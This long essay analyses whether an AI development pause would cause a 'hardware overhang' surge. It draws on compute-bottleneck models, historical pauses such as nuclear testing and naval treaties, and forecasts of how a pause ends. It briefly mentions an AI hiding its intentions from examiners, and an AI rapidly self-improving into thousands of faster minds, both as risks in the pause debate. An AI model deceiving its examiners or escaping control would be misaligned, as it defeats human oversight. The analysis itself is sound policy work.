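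Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic research, which they acknowledge is contestable. Neither people nor AI systems appear in the second equation, so in their model AI can't speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. When they add human researchers in an appendix, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. The result hardly changes because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, but an unlimited supply of AI researchers might change it a lot.

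Whether computing power saved up during a pause turns into fast progress depends on how well research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two opposite estimates. In its basic calculation, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so more researchers can make up for missing chips. When the calculation accounts for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues more confidently that labour can replace compute, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. It concludes that AI systems that fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months on fixed hardware.

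The effect of a restraint also depends on which compute it limits. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of a developer's research compute. If so, a rule against very large training runs would leave most experiments unaffected, and algorithmic progress could continue. A limit on all the compute that AI companies use would slow that progress far more.

The model doesn't rule out a surge either. If developers came out of a pause with many unused chips, their compute would grow very fast for a while, and the time horizon would grow with it. The equations don't determine how fast, because they leave out the time it takes to install chips, do the research and train a model.

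### With a tenth of the compute

A sudden cut in compute is also hard to model, a problem researchers addressed in July 2026 with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Suppose a company loses 90% of its compute for each of experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Most models of AI progress multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by today's algorithmic efficiency. If we divide that compute total by ten, the company seems to lose the AI it has already trained. If we leave the total unchanged, every new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut seems to do little harm.

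The modified version counts compute as the company spends it, at the efficiency of the time:

K′ = P × S

K is the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, K′ is its increase per year, P is the amount of training arithmetic per year, and S is algorithmic efficiency. The speed of progress v is the growth rate of K, or P × S / K. Cutting P to a tenth therefore cuts v to a tenth immediately. It then recovers somewhat:

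v′ = v × (u − v)

where u is the growth rate of P × S. While u is larger than v, progress speeds up, until the two are equal. If the hardware stays fixed from then on, the company ends up advancing at the pace of its algorithmic progress.

That pace has fallen too, because the company can do fewer experiments. In the model, the growth rate of S equals research effort divided by S^b, where b measures how quickly the easy improvements run out. If the cut divides research effort by r, then at any given level of capability the company advances N times more slowly than one that kept its compute:

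N = r^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

When b is zero, the slowdown is r. As b grows, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten, because a company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and algorithms get harder to improve as they get better. For example, if r is 2.5, a figure based on interviews and surveys of researchers, and b is 2, progress is 6.3 times slower.

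Simulations over the whole range of plausible parameters gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. For a cut two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median was about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. The baseline is a company with ten times as much compute, also frozen, so the result doesn't measure the slowdown relative to today's rapid compute growth. The model also treats training as one continuous run, but real developers sometimes start again from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the machines.

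Under the same equations, P rises tenfold when the company gets its compute back, so it at first progresses ten times faster than it did the day before. But it progresses only 10/N times as fast as an equally capable company that never lost its compute, or about 1.7 times as fast if N is six. This advantage comes from algorithms the restored company had developed but lacked the compute to exploit, and it fades as the company uses them. The surge would be larger if the company got back more or better chips than it had lost.

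How much restraint achieves also depends on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, fully automated coding arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing, but in 2039 if growth in training and experimental compute stops at the start of 2027. If that growth stops at the start of 2029, automated coding is delayed by only about a year, because developers already have most of the compute they need by then.

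### Methods that pay off only at scale

These models represent algorithmic efficiency by a single number, although some methods, such as the transformer, save more in larger training runs. To measure other improvements, Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a small transformer and recorded how much more compute it then needed for the same result. Each removal less than doubled the compute needed. All the improvements they tested together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made small models 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

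Large models benefited much more than small ones. The extrapolated gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023, but less than a hundredfold in small runs. The larger figure is well below the 20,000-fold extrapolation that Ho discusses. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers each, so the figures for large runs are uncertain.

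A cap could mislead researchers about that balance. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. They had derived it partly from very small models, which made it wrong for large ones, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The two rules do about equally well in small runs, so under a cap the field might have kept the worse one for years without noticing. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Researchers who could run only small experiments would not pursue them.

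But methods that depend on scale can also add to an overhang. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. During a cap on training, researchers could keep inventing such algorithms without getting better models, and all of the gain would arrive when the cap was lifted. To do this, they would have to recognise from small-scale evidence that a method would work well at large scale. Researchers managed this with the transformer, which was already clearly better than an LSTM in small runs, though by much less than in large ones.

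### Companies that started late

Nobody has paused all frontier AI development and then resumed it, so the nearest evidence on speed comes from companies that started late. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company bought its own processors for its model Grok 3 and built the Colossus data centre, which held over 100,000 of them, in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that such a build usually takes one to two years. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was roughly level with the best models at the time. A company with enough money had gone from nothing to somewhere near the frontier in less than two years.

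This is good evidence that a developer can get chips running quickly if they are for sale, but weaker evidence that fast progress would follow. When xAI trained Grok 3, rivals had already shown that a model of that quality was possible, found methods that worked, published many of them and trained engineers whom a new company could hire. If every developer stops, no one is ahead to copy, and whoever trains the first much larger model after the pause has to solve the new problems without help.

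The formal model of catching up in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) depends on the same condition. In it, hardware and algorithmic gains benefit every developer, which lets smaller companies close in on the frontier. According to the paper, secrecy could slow them substantially, but they would still catch up in the long run if some progress were shared. Late entrants are therefore a better guide to a restraint on one company or country than to a worldwide pause, because a company that stops alone can learn from those that continue.

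### Progress without larger training runs

A cap might even help algorithms improve, because researchers who can't get more chips have a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer. Those methods could make larger runs more productive later. People usually cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained strong models under American export controls. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. Ten savings of 1.2 would reach a factor of about six if they multiplied in full. The post-2017 changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested fell short of that when combined, but they worked about equally well at every model size, so developers could carry these gains over to bigger models.

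Stein-Perlman doubts that a company barred from larger runs would find many more such methods, because if it could have improved its algorithms much faster by moving people or money, it should already have done so. This argument is convincing for a pause of a few months, given how much money leading companies already save through efficiency. It is less convincing for a pause of several years, because staff can learn new specialities and companies can hire different people.

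Developers can also get more out of existing models by letting them reason for longer before answering, or by giving them better software for carrying out tasks and checking the results. If a model succeeds half the time and a reliable checker can pick out the right answer, a second independent attempt raises the success rate to 75%. Early tests suggest that written instructions for particular jobs raise AI agents' success rate by about 16 percentage points. According to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, moving to reasoning models is roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

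These gains aren't saved up during a pause, because people use better tools as soon as they have them. They shorten the delay without adding much to the surge afterwards, though some of the tools would also work with the next, larger model on the day it appeared. The more immediate problem is that a rule meant to postpone a particular dangerous ability could fail, because developers might reach that ability during the pause with a model they had trained before it began.

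## What happened when other technologies were paused

Wars, treaties and regulators have held back many technologies, and some of those restraints later ended. If inputs that build up during a pause usually lead to fast progress afterwards, some of these technologies should have grown unusually quickly once the restraints ended. Heninger looked for examples in 2023 and found none, apart from one partial match. Some cases outside his study look more like a surge, but they could have other explanations.

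### A search through several hundred graphs

Heninger used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The other, by AI Impacts, has 21 case studies from an investigation of sudden jumps in technology, most of which show how the best performance achieved changed over time. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

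He looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, then a flat stretch, then a steep climb back to the old trend. When he found one, he checked the history. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, and the later climb had to come from inputs that had kept improving in the meantime. An input could be a single component, such as a car's engine, or a country's general industrial capacity. He also started from the history, by thinking of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

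Most of the graphs looked nothing like an overhang. Many had no clear trend, and many others had a pause followed by growth at the same speed or slower. Sudden jumps were uncommon and were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause.

One reader was puzzled that every example in the essay seemed to be a good example of overhang. The reply was that Heninger had written up only the cases closest to an overhang and left out the hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like an overhang.

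### Jet engines and the land speed record

The closest match is the land speed record. It stood at about 370 miles per hour in 1939, and nobody broke it again until 1947, when it rose to 394. By 1963 it was still only just over 400, about a tenth higher than in 1939. It then rose by almost half, to just over 600, in a little more than two years.

Engines explain most of this. The Second World War stopped the record attempts by moving industry to more urgent work, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. At first only the military could get these engines, and private buyers had little chance of owning one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963. The pause therefore had an outside cause, an input (engines) kept improving during it, and growth was faster afterwards.

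But the drivers did not fully catch up. The record stayed below the line Heninger extrapolated from 1920–1940, and then stalled again. No catch-up growth followed an earlier pause in the same record. The war was also an unusual restraint, because it sped up work on jet engines while it stopped the racing. A cap on AI training would probably not speed up work on chips in the same way.

The jump came 18 years after the war ended and about five years after jet engines went on sale. Heninger suggests that it took this long because few people cared enough about the record to pay for it. Even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car sooner, and growth would have been smoother. AI companies have far more money, so a surge after an AI pause could be faster than the land speed surge.

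### Optical cables, particle accelerators and Prohibition

The graph that looks most like a pause followed by catch-up is for optical cables. It shows how much data a cable can carry, multiplied by the distance. This figure grew steadily, stalled, climbed rapidly back to its old trend and then followed that trend for more than a decade. The stall came from the technology itself, not from an imposed pause. Each generation of cable improved quickly and then levelled off until a new design replaced it. Most new generations needed one big change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger jump.

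Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern, with three waves of growth from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Existing designs gave diminishing returns until physicists found better ones. Heninger excludes both technologies because their slow periods had technical causes, so they can't show what happens after a ban. Both technologies are more relevant to the older meaning of hardware overhang, in which the software comes late. The cables show that a technology can return to its trend once engineers solve a problem that held it back, but not that unused inputs had piled up in the meantime.

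The United States banned alcoholic drinks during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. Meanwhile, American industry became much more efficient and foreign producers kept making alcohol. These outside developments could have allowed legal American brewers and distillers to return with much lower costs. Heninger could not determine whether they did, because economists recorded prices too differently before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. But this is weak evidence about costs, since repeal came during the Great Depression and people's habits may also have changed.

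### The return of nuclear testing in 1961

A much larger surge followed the nuclear test moratorium, which Heninger's study does not cover. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October, before negotiations on a permanent ban opened. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over West Berlin.

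The Arms Control Association lists the number of nuclear tests by each country. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, gives the explosive power of the atmospheric tests only. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Soviet tests | American tests | Atmospheric tests by all countries, megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
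| 1957 | 16 | 32 | 9.6 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 | 56.8 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 | 86.5 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 | 170.4 |
| 1963 | 0 | 47 | 0 |

At its 1958 rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all after the moratorium ended, so by this measure it made up for the whole pause. The United States carried out 106, about a third of what it would have done at its own 1958 rate. This somewhat understates how far the United States caught up, because its last-minute tests made 1958 an exceptional year. At 1957 rates, the Soviet Union carried out more than twice the expected number of tests, and the United States carried out about five-sixths of the expected number.

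Preparation explains part of the difference. In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests for many months. The United States had only small underground tests ready, according to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Kennedy said the country would never again accept a moratorium without inspections. He argued that a free society can't keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country breaks an agreement. Kennedy was defending a decision to resume testing, but the slow American start supports his point.

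The rebound in explosive power was even larger. Atmospheric tests averaged about 28 megatons a year from 1954 to 1958. At that rate, the next four years would have added 112 megatons. The actual total was 257 megatons, more than all countries had exploded in the atmosphere from 1945 to 1958, and nearly all of it came in the last 16 months. If the harm from testing depends on total explosive power, the pause was followed by more harm than testing at the earlier rate would have caused.

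But more and larger explosions don't necessarily mean better weapons. The moratorium banned tests but let countries keep making bombs, and Wellerstein writes that stockpiles kept growing while innovation in warheads stalled. According to Kennedy, American scientists had analysed the data from 1958 repeatedly and could learn nothing more from it. They needed new explosions to make progress, much as AI researchers need large training runs to find out which methods work at scale.

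Much of what the designers needed for the best-known Soviet test of 1961 was older than the moratorium. Premier Nikita Khrushchev told them in July that testing would resume, and by 30 October they had built and exploded a 50-megaton bomb, now called Tsar Bomba. It was more than three times as powerful as the American test that had held the record since 1954. The designers used a principle that Soviet scientists had tested in February 1958, and a casing left over from an abandoned bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons. In the late 1950s, American scientists had assured their air force that they could supply a 60-megaton bomb without testing it. Both countries could probably have built an enormous bomb earlier, but by 1961 Khrushchev had a stronger political reason to want one.

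It is less clear how much the Soviet Union learned from the other tests. Kennedy said that more than half of them were for developing new weapons, and that they had led to major gains in large but light warheads. But according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Andrei Sakharov, who led the work on the 50-megaton bomb, told Khrushchev in July 1961 that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Neither man was neutral, since Kennedy wanted support for American tests and Sakharov wanted to prevent Soviet ones.

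The moratorium ended because the crisis over Berlin made both governments want to look strong, and they might have tested more in 1961 even without a backlog. In 1962, the Americans expected another ban and tried to finish their atmospheric tests before it. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. The worldwide total fell from 178 tests in 1962 to 50 in 1963 and 60 in 1964, close to the 55 in 1957.

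### Battleships after the treaties

Naval treaties lasted much longer than the test moratorium. At the Washington conference of 1921–1922, the major powers agreed to pause battleship building and limit the size of their fleets. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan welcomed the building "holiday" but were less happy with the proposed 5:5:3 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets. A 1930 treaty extended the limits until the end of 1936.

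Britain planned new battleships before the naval treaties restricting their construction expired. In January 1936, its government approved a schedule for ten by 1940–41, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. That July, *Naval Building* (1936), a newspaper report from London, quoted the navy minister's plan to start two of them as soon as the Washington treaty permitted. Britain laid their keels the day after the treaties expired, as the British Paramount News newsreel *Two for Navy* (1937) recorded. By late July 1937, it had five battleships under construction, while the United States had two and Japan was listed as having none, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Naval Building* (1937).

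The end of the limits may not fully explain the jump from no battleships to five in seven months. Other countries had started building before the limits lapsed, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history. Germany had already laid down its first battleship since 1918, Italy began two in 1934 and France began one in 1935. Many existing ships were nearly 20 years old, so navies also had a backlog of replacements to build, which can produce a burst of construction even if shipbuilding methods haven't improved. A new treaty also still limited British battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, so the restrictions were only partly lifted.

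A critic of Heninger's study thought the American navy was a better example. Aircraft improved throughout the treaty years while the United States built few warships. The critic counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and calculated that the carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The navy's total tonnage apparently rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11 million in 1945.

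Heninger found that the tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps for the Italian one, but for no other great power. Naval Gazing then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mix warships with supply ships and ships in reserve, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even accurate figures would mostly have reflected how much a country was spending on its navy. The Americans built so many carriers because they were at war, and most of that growth came five or more years after the treaties lapsed.

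The critic conceded, though, that even if progress is very fast after a pause, a technology can still end up less advanced than it would have been without the pause. The critic was worried about a sudden change in the balance of power. On this view, Japan planned for a war against the fleet it could see and then faced a far larger one.

### Two pauses in biology

In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources. Scientists feared that they might accidentally create dangerous organisms. The academy couldn't enforce the halt, but scientists respected it. At the Asilomar Conference in 1975, they agreed to prohibit some experiments and take precautions with others. The National Institutes of Health then required the researchers it funded to follow guidelines like these.

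Other biological research continued during the halt, so the inputs could accumulate, but they had little time to do so. The method was also only a few years old, so there was no established trend to compare later growth with. Heninger notes that the rules are still stricter than before 1974, although regulators have relaxed some of them.

A more recent pause applied to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such studies on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It exempted some projects and lifted the pause in December 2017, after which officials had to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The pause never applied to laboratories abroad or privately funded work. A change in the number of experiments after 2017 would therefore be hard to interpret.

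In both cases, a temporary stop gave scientists and officials time to write permanent rules. If an AI pause ended this way, companies might have plenty of unused chips but could start using them only as fast as the new rules allowed.

### Nuclear power and a million-fold price cut

Heninger also uses nuclear power to show that people don't normally expect an overhang. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s. Safety rules then became stricter and construction costs rose steeply. People who want looser rules say costs could fall tenfold, back to 1960s levels. If the old trend had continued despite the regulations, loosening them should make reactors about a million times cheaper.

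The factor of a million comes from a line fitted to just four years of data, 1963 to 1966. On that line, costs fall a hundredfold between 2000 and 2023, or tenfold every 11 or 12 years. From 1966 to 2023 they would fall roughly 100,000-fold, and returning to 1960s costs would add another factor of ten. Heninger accepts that extending the line this far is probably unreasonable.

One of his readers considered nuclear power a clear case of unused designs. Engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built, and the industry lacks much of the workforce, mining and manufacturing it would otherwise have had. If the rules were relaxed, the reader expected the industry to grow slowly while companies built up that capacity, then faster, but not fast enough to catch up completely. The cost of materials would also keep reactors from becoming a million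 times cheaper.

The reader's forecast is more plausible than either a million-fold price cut or no catch-up at all. It also shows why it matters which inputs survive a restraint. Reactor designs can stay on file for decades, while skilled workers retire or change jobs. In AI, published methods would survive a long pause much better than a team experienced in keeping huge training runs from failing. The forecast is untested because the United States has not returned to the rules of the 1960s.

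### Why surges might be rare

Heninger's first explanation is that governments seldom remove a restraint completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is about to expire, and the industry may have less money to oppose it. Heninger cites a preprint on policies that American states decided by narrow votes. About 40% of them were still in force a century later, so policies can last a long time, though most of these had ended by then. This evidence doesn't show whether an AI pause would be easier or harder to end than other restraints.

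Investors and researchers may also leave the field. Investors fund a new technology because they expect large profits later, and even a temporary ban makes those profits less likely. Heninger thinks investors could return quickly after a pause, but by then students would have chosen other careers and experienced researchers might have left. Kennedy's argument about standby laboratories is consistent with this. The Soviet Union avoided the problem by preparing before it resumed testing. AI companies could similarly keep their researchers if a pause allowed work on smaller models.

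The third explanation is that the input, jet engines, kept improving without any orders from racing drivers, who made up almost none of the market. AI developers are far more important customers for chip makers, so a pause could slow chip progress too, depending on what the pause limits.

A reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that AI may catch up more after a pause than most technologies do. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, the reader wrote, so stopping that research leaves little to catch up on. AI may depend more on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. This is a good reason not to treat AI as an average technology, but cheaper chips alone would make up only a few months of a three-year pause. Most of the possible catch-up would have to come from better algorithms, which require research on AI itself.

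### How much these cases can show

The cases differ so much that a single success rate would be misleading. They compare as follows:

| Case | Did inputs keep improving? | Was release sudden and complete? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records, 1939–1963 | Yes, especially aircraft engines | No, jet engines became available gradually | Two years of rapid growth, ending below the old trend |
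| Optical cables and particle accelerators | Yes | There was no outside restraint | Rapid growth when better designs arrived |
| Alcohol in the US, 1920–1933 | Probably | Sudden, but not complete everywhere | Lower consumption than before, with costs unknown |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Partly: stockpiles grew, but warhead research stalled | Yes, until the 1963 treaty | A short surge in the number and power of tests |
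| Battleships, 1922–1936 | Partly | Sudden for Britain, but size limits remained | Rapid building, with rearmament and ageing fleets as other causes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Yes, but only briefly | No, guidelines replaced the halt | No earlier trend to compare with |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | Yes | No, case-by-case review replaced the pause | No clear measure of growth |
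| US nuclear power since the 1960s | Partly: designs improved, but the industry shrank | Not released | Costs stayed high |

None of these cases is a clean test of the overhang argument. A clean test would need a restraint imposed from outside, inputs that kept improving during the pause, a complete lifting of the restraint, and a reliable measure of progress before and after. Nuclear testing comes closest to a complete lifting, but the number of tests measures activity more than progress. The land speed record is a good measure of progress, but drivers did not get the new engines immediately after the war ended.

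Most of the several hundred graphs Heninger examined could not have shown an overhang, because nobody had stopped the technology. He doesn't report the more important number, which is how many technologies were paused by outside forces and then free to resume. One critic argued that surges are rare in history because such pauses are rare. Heninger's method can't rule this out, since he mainly started with the shapes of the graphs and looked for a cause only when a graph had the right shape.

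Even five clean cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. If they were a random sample and none returned to the old trend, a true rate of full catch-up as high as 45% would still be consistent with the data at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. We have fewer than five clean cases, and the cases in the table are not a random sample.

The history helps separate two questions. The first is whether a surge is likely to follow a restraint on AI. Many past restraints lasted or gave way to other rules, which supports Heninger's doubts. The second is whether AI developers would advance quickly if a restraint ended suddenly and they had a large stock of unused chips and methods. Bans that never ended provide no evidence about that. Nuclear testing and British shipbuilding show that people who have prepared can act within days of a restraint ending, though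 building a better technology may take them much longer.

Heninger concludes that AI progress after a pause would be more likely to continue at its old speed or a slower one than to surge. That is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about how the pause would work, but a much weaker one for a plan that lets research and chip production continue and ends every limit on a set date. AI can also increasingly do much of the research needed to improve itself, which none of the technologies in the table could do. AI developers might therefore turn unused resources into progress faster than racing drivers, shipbuilders or bomb designers did.

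## How an AI pause would end

A surge after an AI pause would require the pause to end more or less suddenly and completely, but governments have seldom lifted restraints on a technology that way. Some opponents of a pause have predicted a jump in capabilities, others a permanent ban or a collapse of investment in AI.

### The prediction of a jump

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire in several ways. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Some development would go underground or move to countries with looser rules. A fast takeoff, in which one or a few AIs become far more capable in a short time, would also be more likely.

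The argument about speed repeats the accumulation argument that algorithmic research might slow a little during the pause, but chips would improve as before, and every company would rush to use them when the pause ended. With gradual progress, developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they build the next ones, but a jump takes away that chance.

Two of Belrose's points are in tension, that some developers would escape a pause and that AI capabilities would jump when it ended. A developer who evades the pause or moves abroad uses new chips as they arrive, so it has no stockpile to put to use later. The more developers do this, the smaller the jump when the pause officially ends, at least for the world as a whole. A pause that many developers escape may still be a bad one, because they may be less careful than those who obey it.

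In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made hardware overhang widely known, lists ways a pause could go wrong. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. One risk is that a massive overhang of compute, algorithms or both leads to explosive advances when the pause ends. These would be riskier than steady progress, and people would have had less opportunity to get used to weaker systems first. The pause could also cause an economic recession, or a temporary moratorium could become a permanent ban. The list is consistent as a set of possibilities, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them.

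Some supporters of a halt reply that a pause has failed if it ends in a burst of rapid progress. They say a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was broad agreement that continuing was safe. This is true by their definition of success, but it helps only if a government could write and enforce such a pause.

### A ban that nobody lifts

Barnett, who had warned of a jump after the ban that the 2023 open letter proposed, made a rather different forecast later that year. He put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would impose legal limits which hold advanced AI back by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. (This is the chance that such limits come about at all, which is not the same as the chance that any particular pause turns into one.)

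Governments could halt AI development indefinitely by passing an open-ended ban, extending a temporary one, or regulating so strictly that nobody can build AI. Barnett's example of an extension is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a programme to close all its reactors.

Barnett thought an AI pause would probably last by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. An AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. If companies had to prove safety before they could continue, he doubted they would manage it within six months, or perhaps even within decades. Fear of a sudden jump in capabilities from the growing overhang would give governments a further reason to keep the ban or loosen it very slowly, which in his forecast would prevent the jump.

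Barnett sorted past moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted, such as the halt to recombinant DNA experiments, and those that became indefinite, such as the bans on human cloning. He put the 1958 nuclear test moratorium in the second group because the 1963 treaty made it law for above-ground tests. But that moratorium broke down in 1961, and the largest series of tests in history came before the treaty. So a moratorium can collapse and be followed by a surge before it becomes permanent.

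An indefinite ban might also lose its effect over time. Barnett estimated that if an international ban raised the cost of computer hardware by 1,000%, falling prices could cancel the increase in about a decade. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, 49% a year, this would take about six years, though such a ban would presumably slow the improvement too. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state to enforce it. If enforcement were weaker, small hidden projects would probably be the first to break the ban, and it would end gradually, through a series of violations.

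### An AI winter

A third forecast came from wolajacy (2026), a LessWrong writer who wants superintelligence built and thinks now may be the best chance. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy argues that only Moore's law and rising investment push AI forward. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, and momentum will be hard to restart once lost. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of scarce funding and slow progress like those AI research went through in earlier decades.

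At the growth rates in the earlier calculation, effective compute would grow at 10% to 15% of its normal speed if cheaper chips were all that remained. Leaving out algorithms seems too pessimistic, though, even if investment pays for many of the experiments behind them. In a milder winter, where spending stays flat and algorithmic research somehow continues at full speed, progress would run at 55% to 68% of normal. Each year of such a winter after the pause would add four to five and a half months to the net delay.

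Whether investors would leave depends on what the pause forbids. A cap on training large models would let companies keep earning money from existing models, though investors who funded data centres expecting much better models might still lose a lot. A ban on building data centres would stop most of the investment directly. So the winter wolajacy describes is most likely under a broad pause, and the jump Belrose describes under a narrow one.

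Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a pause to end in something between a winter and a fresh start. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht sees little or no compute overhang today, because developers have made each breakthrough at about the time computers became powerful enough to support it. Leicht also wants to keep the advantages of having several private companies lead the field and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up the industry, governments or autocracies might lead whatever replaced it.

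*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, objects that a pause is meant to buy time and that nobody is proposing to reset the conditions of AI development at random. In an answer published with it, Leicht accepted that his essay had not developed this point well, and argued that the financial and corporate structure behind AI would probably not survive a pause. Some of the chips would go to other uses. But everybody would now know that advanced AI is possible, and people who wanted it would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ways chosen to avoid detection by those enforcing the pause. Leicht is worried about who would make progress after the pause, and does not predict that it would be fast. The old leaders' idle chips would matter less if other people with other methods took over.

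Another part of the reply is that the overhang matters little, because automating AI research will speed up progress far more. That may be right in the short run, while the overhang is as small as it is today. But after a long pause the two effects would multiply each other, because idle chips could run more automated researchers.

### Putting odds on the endings

A pause could lead to a permanent ban that denies humanity AI's benefits, an AI winter that ruins the industry, or a sudden jump in capabilities, but a critic can't consistently predict all three from the same pause. If the ban is never lifted, capabilities can't jump when it ends. If investment has collapsed, few companies will have the money to train a far larger model the day after the pause ends.

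It is still reasonable to fear that a pause will never end, that investment will collapse before it ends, and that it will end in a surge, as long as the probabilities add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 30% chance of a pause never ending and, if it does end, a 40% chance that investment has collapsed by then. That leaves 42% for every other ending. If half of that is for gradual endings, the chance of a surge is 21%. That may well be too high for comfort, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that a pause leads to a surge.

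The outcomes can also occur one after another. A ban might last twenty years and then collapse, or the industry might recover from an AI winter with two decades of chip improvements to use. Here too, the critic has to say when the surge would come, because a jump in twenty years is an odd objection to a pause if the same capability would otherwise arrive in three.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI development would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. If AI is so valuable, she writes, people will probably not forget about it. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace is writing from one side of the debate, as she wants the public to understand the costs of unchecked AI development. If almost every pause ends, the third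 premise of the overhang argument is nearly always true in some form, and supporters of a pause need to plan for its end.

Her point is strongest against the idea that people would forget or lose interest. It is weaker against Barnett's argument that people would stay interested but be unable to agree that it is safe to go on. Some supporters also see a permanent pause as a deliberate option. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause lasting decades, during which people would either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

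### How those who want a halt answer

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reply to the overhang argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* They argue that racing ahead wouldn't keep progress gradual anyway, because intelligence seems to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee minds to human minds was gradual on a human timescale but very quick by the standards of evolution. Similarly, an AI that needed a large part of the world's computers might invent algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand AIs, all smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. There is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

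If they are right, an overhang already exists because programs are inefficient, and no schedule of steady development will remove it. That weakens the case for speed, but a pause could still increase the danger, because a later invention of the same kind would have more and better chips to run on. Their answer is to keep the pause in place until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of building AIs whose goals reliably match what people intend.

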